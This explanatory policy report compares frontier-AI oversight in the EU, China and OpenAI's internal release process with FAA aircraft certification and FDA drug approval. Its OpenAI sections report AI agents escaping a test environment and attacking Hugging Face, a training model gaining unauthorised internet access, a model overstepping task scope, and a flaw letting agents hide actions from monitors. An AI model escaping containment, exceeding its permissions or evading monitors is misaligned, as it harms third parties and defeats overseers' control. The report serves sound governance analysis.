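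In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. By mid-October the AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents. On November 6 it sent them further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

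Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, ECO reported. These gaps matter because the regulator relies mainly on what developers tell it. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups also argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check them.

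The incidents also exposed a legal gap. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers concluded that it did not cover accidents in testing at all, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that view, the Commission might have no power over an unreleased model until this had happened.

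The Commission's October requests only sought information, though Punto Informatico calls them an investigation. Hardwareluxx noted that month that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step, and the open letter was still urging the Commission to move beyond information requests. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but she has yet to use her powers to enforce that principle.

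### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

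The provider files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The filing includes the provider's user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own security assessment. The provincial office reviews the file, tests the model and passes the case to the CAC's national office for further review. If the service passes, it gets a registration number, which it must display to users. An app that only connects to a model someone else has registered can use a lighter procedure at the provincial office.

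The Chinese term for this procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on file. In practice the procedure works as an approval, because a company cannot safely open its chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted the filing.

The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. The wording of the Measures also does not clearly require registration when a developer publishes a model's weights without running a public service.

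### What the Chinese test measures

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that set sample sizes and pass marks for the procedure. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it as the main reference on November 1, 2025 and kept the main ones. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to ignore it.

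| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 randomly chosen items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model answers test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
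| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, damaging the country's image, and spreading terrorism, obscenity or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other three groups are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

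The last two tests in the table are in tension. A developer could make a chatbot politically safe by having it refuse anything about Chinese history or government, but the questions it must answer include those subjects, so it has to discuss them in an acceptable way.

The pass marks suit a test of ordinary behaviour. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. If it gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, the chance of seeing such an answer in 1,000 randomly chosen questions is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 percent, and it would count as only one of the 100 permitted failures. A larger sample would make rare bad answers easier to catch, but it would not reveal a capability that none of the questions tests.

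Some Chinese officials and experts do worry about severe harm. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or be used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses them at greater length, but it is voluntary.

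### How many services, and how long they wait

The CAC had registered 302 generative-AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total had passed 700 by the end of 2025, excluding apps that used the lighter procedure. The regulator can evidently handle a large number of cases, although many of these services are specialised products far from the frontier.

Waiting times are much less clear. The Measures set no deadline for reviewing a generative-AI service, whereas China's older procedure for registering recommendation algorithms allows 30 working days once the documents are complete. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, but it was among the first and the authorities had known of it for months. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported one Hangzhou company's account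 of failing at its first attempt, receiving no clear explanation and needing months to pass. The CAC publishes the services that succeed but does not disclose how long they waited or how many others failed, so nobody outside it can calculate an average wait.

### Who signs, and for what

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A model with systemic risk reaching the EU market | A generative-AI service opening to the mainland public |
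| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, and then the CAC |
| Main evidence | The developer's risk assessment and, with two exceptions, an external evaluation | The developer's security assessment and the officials' own tests |
| Main risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Political content, discrimination, commercial and personal rights |
| If the authority objects | It can order changes, restrict or recall the model, or impose a fine | The service does not open |

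Both systems rely heavily on the developer's own work. TC260-003 required three people to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The European code lets each company decide who approves the model report, though it calls for clear responsibilities up to board level. China's rule makes it easier to tell whom to blame if an assessment is false.

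A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon might well pass the Chinese test if it avoided politically sensitive output. In Europe, its developer would have to look for that danger and report the findings, but if the developer wrongly judged the risk acceptable, the model would be on sale before any official had to read the report. The European assessment is much closer to what a review of frontier models needs to cover. China's experience is more useful on procedure, because it shows that a government can make hundreds of services wait for an official decision. It doesn't show whether officials could make sound decisions about severe harm.

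## How do developers approve their own models, and what do outside assessors see?

In the United States and Europe, the company that built a frontier model also decides whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says companies typically make two internal assessments. One team measures what the model can do, and then the company judges whether the safeguards are good enough for those abilities. Outside assessors can check either step, but the company chooses when to bring them in and how much to show them.

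### Who signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" for models that create a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

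"Severe harm" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the state laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to comply with California's law and the European code, uses the lower figures. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the European code.

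Under the Preparedness Framework, staff test a model before deployment and write a report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, staff write a second report on how harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends release or stronger safeguards, or asks for more evidence.

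| Question | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers a decision? | A new or updated deployment, including some internal ones, that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no earlier safeguards report covers |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair the company's leadership appoints |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
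| What does the board see? | Its Safety and Security Committee can follow the process, review decisions and demand reports |
| Who can overrule? | The board can reverse a decision or require a different course |

The advisory group cannot hold a model back, because the framework lets the leadership decide without it. The executive who makes the decision also picks the advisers and runs the business that earns money from the release. The board is the only real check, but it does not have to approve a release in advance. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. That gives the board a good reason to stop a profitable but dangerous release, if it reviews the release in time.

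The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger concession in February 2026, when its policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In August 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier models) had listed conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies shared. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Developers at the frontier are often close together,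 so the pledge no longer applies when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, although a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra while the model was still in development. On August 7, 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, though it had not established that Astra was Critical. It continued testing but paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

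OpenAI had another reason to be cautious, because other models it had developed had attacked Hugging Face the month before. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Staff now had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security breach was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covered. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

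On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The designation determined the conditions of release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's rules allow the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

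An outsider could not have checked that decision against the 2025 framework, because the framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified one, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August the company was still rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By then OpenAI already had a model that might qualify as Critical. The pauses were real and expensive, and no law required them, but a company that sets the standard this late can tailor it to its product.

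### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In its next decision, in late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. A company can partly deal with a dangerous skill by choosing its customers carefully, but that helps much less when the model oversteps the instructions of customers who mean no harm.

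OpenAI had also just failed to contain a research model. On September 20, while still in training, the model exploited a faulty setting in the network's address system and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent this incident, because it happened during training.

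On September 29 OpenAI proposed that developers work towards safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

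By November 18, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company therefore reviews a model once before employees use it for practical work and again before customers use it. The post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review every deployment in scope.

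In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in the newsletter thezvi, it was also the company's first public release to reach High in AI self-improvement. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore stopped that model permanently but delayed the product line by only weeks.

### What outsiders could see before November

Outside testers often worked with incomplete access. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify that the final version's safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked known serious attacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence of this.

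OpenAI also controlled what the testers published. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

A pilot that summer gave outsiders more access. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. They found flaws, including one that could let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes.

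OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot review of its AI monitoring system, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators can learn a great deal under such terms, but the public cannot tell how much of it they were allowed to report.

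### The pledges and the accord

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement on controls and audits that cannot be enforced in court.

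An auditor under the accord could do its job by checking a company's controls periodically, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could look around and follow up anything odd.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. In a post on the agreements, the newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

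| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its activity and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
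| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

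Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

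The rule on conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account out of the report when no document supports it.

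METR can set its own priorities only within the chosen training run, although it had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of incidents inside the company. The published terms do not let any of the four organisations stop a release. The organisations can warn OpenAI and, within limits, the public, but the chief executive decides whether to release the model.

### Is this employee-level access?

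Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to their narrow scope and to the limits on whom the assessors may talk to, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. OpenAI's own models can have more access than the assessors, because employees can connect the models to Slack once they are in internal use, according to IT之家.

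Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three may hold a grudge, but they had seen the negotiations from the inside. thezvi notes that OpenAI had reportedly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, which may make their former colleagues warier of talking to assessors.

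OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. The Straits Times reports that companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That is a fair reason to control devices and check reports for confidential details, but a weaker one for keeping assessors away from employees who want to raise a concern, since a confidentiality agreement could cover those conversations too.

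As thezvi points out, none of the four initial assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that these assessors will check the company's internal sign-off, because an assessor could find that a test was sound without learning whether executives had ignored its result. OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

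## What does aircraft certification show about delegated review?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This practice, called delegation, has coexisted with a very good safety record. It also contributed to the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other.

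### From application to certificate

Before airlines can fly a new kind of aircraft, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. (The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals.) The FAA's *Type Certification* (Order 8110.4C, 2023) sets out the procedure.

The manufacturer usually briefs officials on the design before applying, so that they can look for unusual features and plan their staffing. It then submits a certification plan with its application. The plan describes the design, proposes the rules it should meet and explains how the company will show that it meets them, for instance by a ground test, a flight test or a calculation. It also contains a schedule and names the delegated reviewers the company wants to use. The company can supply parts of the plan later, but officials should reject the application if the plan doesn't convince them that the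 company understands how much work is involved.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet, including which version of each rule applies. This is normally the version in force on the date of application. Once the manufacturer has agreed to the list, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it needs to correct an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other manufacturers to change. A company can therefore spend years on a design without the requirements changing. However, an application for a large airliner expires after five years, and a slow project may then have to meet newer rules.

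Next, the two sides complete the certification plan. Before FAA staff approve detailed test plans or witness tests, they should be satisfied that the certification plan would prove compliance if it succeeded. Each test plan defines in advance what counts as a pass. Inspectors also check that the part being tested matches the drawings, since a good result from a different part provides little evidence about the design.

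The manufacturer "shows" that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA "finds" that it does. The company writes reports explaining how test results and calculations show that the design meets a rule, and the FAA decides whether the evidence is convincing. In flight testing, the company's pilots normally fly first, and FAA pilots then repeat a selection of the tests. Even if the design meets every rule, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe. The company signs a statement of compliance, which is subject to rules against falsification, and the FAA issues the certificate.

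On large projects, a board of FAA managers meets with the manufacturer before each new phase. These meetings are less strict than the approval gates in most proposals for AI. Different parts of the aircraft move through the process at different speeds, and the board can let a project continue before some requirements are settled if the manufacturer accepts the risk of having to redesign and retest. But FAA staff are not allowed to promise a certification date.

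### Features that no rule foresaw

When a design has a novel feature that existing rules don't cover adequately, the FAA can write a special condition, a rule for that one project. The local certification office identifies the feature and drafts the condition with the manufacturer. The FAA's policy division reviews the draft and usually publishes it for comment before making it final. Officials can amend a special condition or add another as they learn more about the design.

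A special condition must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, so officials cannot use a novel feature to justify tightening the standards generally. In the 1980s, the FAA wrote special conditions for small aeroplanes whose main structure was made of composite materials. It added standards for such structures to the ordinary rules in 1993, so the special conditions were no longer needed.

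Officials have gentler options too. If a design doesn't literally comply with a rule but compensates in some other way, they can find that it has an equivalent level of safety. They can also grant an exemption if doing so serves the public interest.

Much of this work begins with an issue paper, for which the FAA (2010) has a standard procedure. An issue paper describes a significant technical or regulatory problem and records how the FAA and the applicant resolve it. The project manager collects the papers in an issues book, so anyone joining the project can see which issues are unresolved. The papers may contain trade secrets and are not generally public, although the certification basis is public.

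These tools all depend on someone recognising that a feature is new. If the manufacturer presents it as a small extension of an old one, the FAA may never write the issue paper.

### Who makes the findings

According to the order, heavy workloads limit the FAA's own involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". Private individuals authorized to act for the FAA, called designees, do most of the rest. The FAA appoints individual engineers with suitable experience, who may be consultants or employees of the manufacturer, and limits each to certain subjects.

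The FAA can also give authority to a whole company through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company then runs a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose the unit's members, about 1,500 people, under FAA-approved procedures. The FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

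FAA managers are supposed to sort findings by how much they would gain from looking at them.

| Finding | Who makes it | What the FAA does |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no further review | The designee | Accepts it |
| Would benefit from review | The designee | May check it, from a quick look to a full evaluation of the method |
| Needs direct involvement | The FAA | Decides, sometimes after a designee's recommendation |

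The last row always includes special conditions and equivalent-safety findings, and should include anything critical to safety. The order also directs staff not to reveal which delegated findings they plan to check. This is sensible because a designee who knows a finding won't be checked has less reason to be careful with it.

By a common estimate, designees carry out more than 90 percent of certification work. That figure counts each task equally, so checking the wording of a cabin sign counts as much as assessing the failure of a flight control. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans by November 2016.

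### A new aircraft on an old certificate

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA approved it on March 8, 2017, as an amendment to the original 737's 1967 certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design.

The FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis* (2017) explains how officials decide which rules apply to a changed aircraft. A significant change normally has to meet current rules, with exceptions for areas it doesn't affect and for cases where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. These exceptions are reasonable because a wing that has flown safely for years doesn't need the same examination as a new one, and manufacturers would improve old aircraft less often if every improvement required a review of the whole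 design.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX close to its predecessor. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to it with little training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of this change. MCAS was software that could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

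The first version of MCAS activated only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It needed readings from two kinds of sensor and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two kinds of reading. A false signal from one angle-of-attack sensor could then activate it. This sensor measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft.

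Under the certification rules, the worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Boeing's safety assessment rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. Using a single sensor was acceptable only if that assumption held. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

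On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157. In its review, the FAA (2022) lists faults including the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

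### What the FAA was told

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed to that description in 2013. Internal records show that the company feared that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training.

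Boeing then failed to submit certification documents on the stronger version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not (Courthouse News, 2020). Boeing's omission is therefore only part of the explanation, because the FAA also failed to pass on what its flight-test staff knew.

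The most useful official account is the Transportation Department inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models.

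The structure of the Boeing unit that approved designs for the FAA did not ensure that its members were independent enough. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it. FAA engineers struggled to supervise Boeing's certification work while doing their own.

Boeing also admitted, in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had given deceptive information about MCAS to the FAA group that sets pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Deception can defeat independent review as well as delegated review.

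The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, is harsher and blames regulatory capture at the FAA. It argues that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice, the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed". That goes a bit far as a judgment of the whole system, but the report is right that compliance checks have limits. Everyone could complete the required steps while repeating a false assumption about pilots from one document to the next.

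After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and did not ground it until three days after the second crash.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA took 20 months to let the MAX fly again. According to HSToday, it made the compliance findings for the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry concluded that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

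Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms.

| Weakness in the MAX case | What the 2020 law provides |
|---|---|
| The FAA lacked documents on the stronger MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that act without a pilot's command |
| Boeing chose its own delegated reviewers | The FAA must approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, from 2022 |
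| Reviewers faced pressure from managers | Companies may not interfere with them, and the FAA assigns advisers whom they can consult |
| Nobody outside Boeing tested its assumption about pilots | The FAA must validate human-factors assumptions before delegating findings on critical design features |
| The rules for changed aircraft missed MCAS | The FAA must review and revise those rules |

The law also allows larger penalties for putting undue pressure on a unit's members, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had just settled two cases involving such pressure for $1.21 million, roughly the discount it had offered Southwest on a single aircraft. A fine of that size would hardly have changed Boeing's decisions.

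Carrying out the law has taken years. The FAA's interim policy on disclosure, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023), came almost three years after the law. In June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open. One was to update the rule on changed products, which had allowed MCAS to be certified as part of an old design.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, which raised doubts more about Boeing's factories than about its designs. Early that year, an expert group that Congress had required reported that Boeing had restructured the unit that does the delegated work to reduce the opportunities for retaliation, but had not removed them. In 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed the unit's authority for three years from June 1. In late September 2025 it also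 let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, work it had taken away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. FAA inspectors and Boeing's designees would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

### How much was delegation to blame?

Delegation probably made the MAX failure more likely, because the people best placed to notice that MCAS had grown worked for a company that wanted to avoid extra scrutiny. It is much less clear that full FAA review would have caught the problem. Government engineers would have needed the documents Boeing failed to submit, or a conversation with their own flight-test colleagues. If they had read only the original description of MCAS, they might well have approved it too.

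The late change to MCAS is at least as important. The early steps settled the requirements and the plan, but in 2016 nothing outside Boeing's control forced anyone to reassess the system. The procedure required Boeing to keep its certification plan current, so the failure lay partly in letting the company decide whether a change mattered. California and New York leave much the same decision to AI developers. A safer rule would require a new review whenever a change undermines an assumption behind the original approval, however small the company thinks the change is.

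This doesn't show that staged certification fails in general. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger, while designees made most certification findings. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit, so the record doesn't prove that delegation works, but it is evidence against the claim that review by people on a company's payroll must lead to unsafe aircraft.

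The official inquiries disagreed less about delegation than the political debate suggests. The DOT Special Committee (2020), a panel appointed by the transportation secretary, considered the system effective overall and wanted to improve delegation rather than abolish it. The inspector general also asked for better supervision. Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more through a law signed on October 5, 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

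The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the certification work alone. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Elwell had an obvious interest in defending the existing system, but even half that many new employees would be a huge expansion. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design in detail and work with the newest methods, while a regulator may struggle to hire people with the same experience.

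The argument from expertise is weaker for MCAS. An FAA engineer did not need rare knowledge to ask what would happen if its one sensor failed, or to question a four-second reaction time. This is a good reason for the FAA to delegate the thousands of routine findings and keep a small, well-informed staff for the few on which an aircraft's safety depends. But choosing those few correctly takes engineers who understand the whole design, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still short of engineers two years after the second crash.

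## What does drug approval show about review deadlines and evidence?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new medicines in the United States, sets target dates for its decisions and usually meets them. The FAA, by contrast, does not let its staff promise a certification date. The FDA can set and meet its dates partly because, by the time a company applies to sell a drug, the company has tested it on people for years and officials have followed the trials.

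### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. This contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

The FDA objects to a trial by ordering a clinical hold, for instance because the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The company can answer the objections, and the FDA should respond within 30 days, but the trial cannot go ahead until the agency lifts the hold. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve each trial.

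*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) describes the three phases that drug trials usually follow. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, typically on fewer than 100 people for several months. Phase 2 takes up to two years and tests the drug on up to several hundred people with the disease. Phase 3 lasts one to four years, involves up to 3,000 people and provides most of the evidence on whether the benefits justify the side effects.

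A drug company can meet FDA officials before the first trial, between phases and before it applies to sell the drug. The meeting after phase 2 is especially important because phase 3 is expensive and the two sides need to agree on its endpoints, the outcomes it will measure. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a tumour shrinking, which doctors can measure long before they know whether the cancer has gone into remission.

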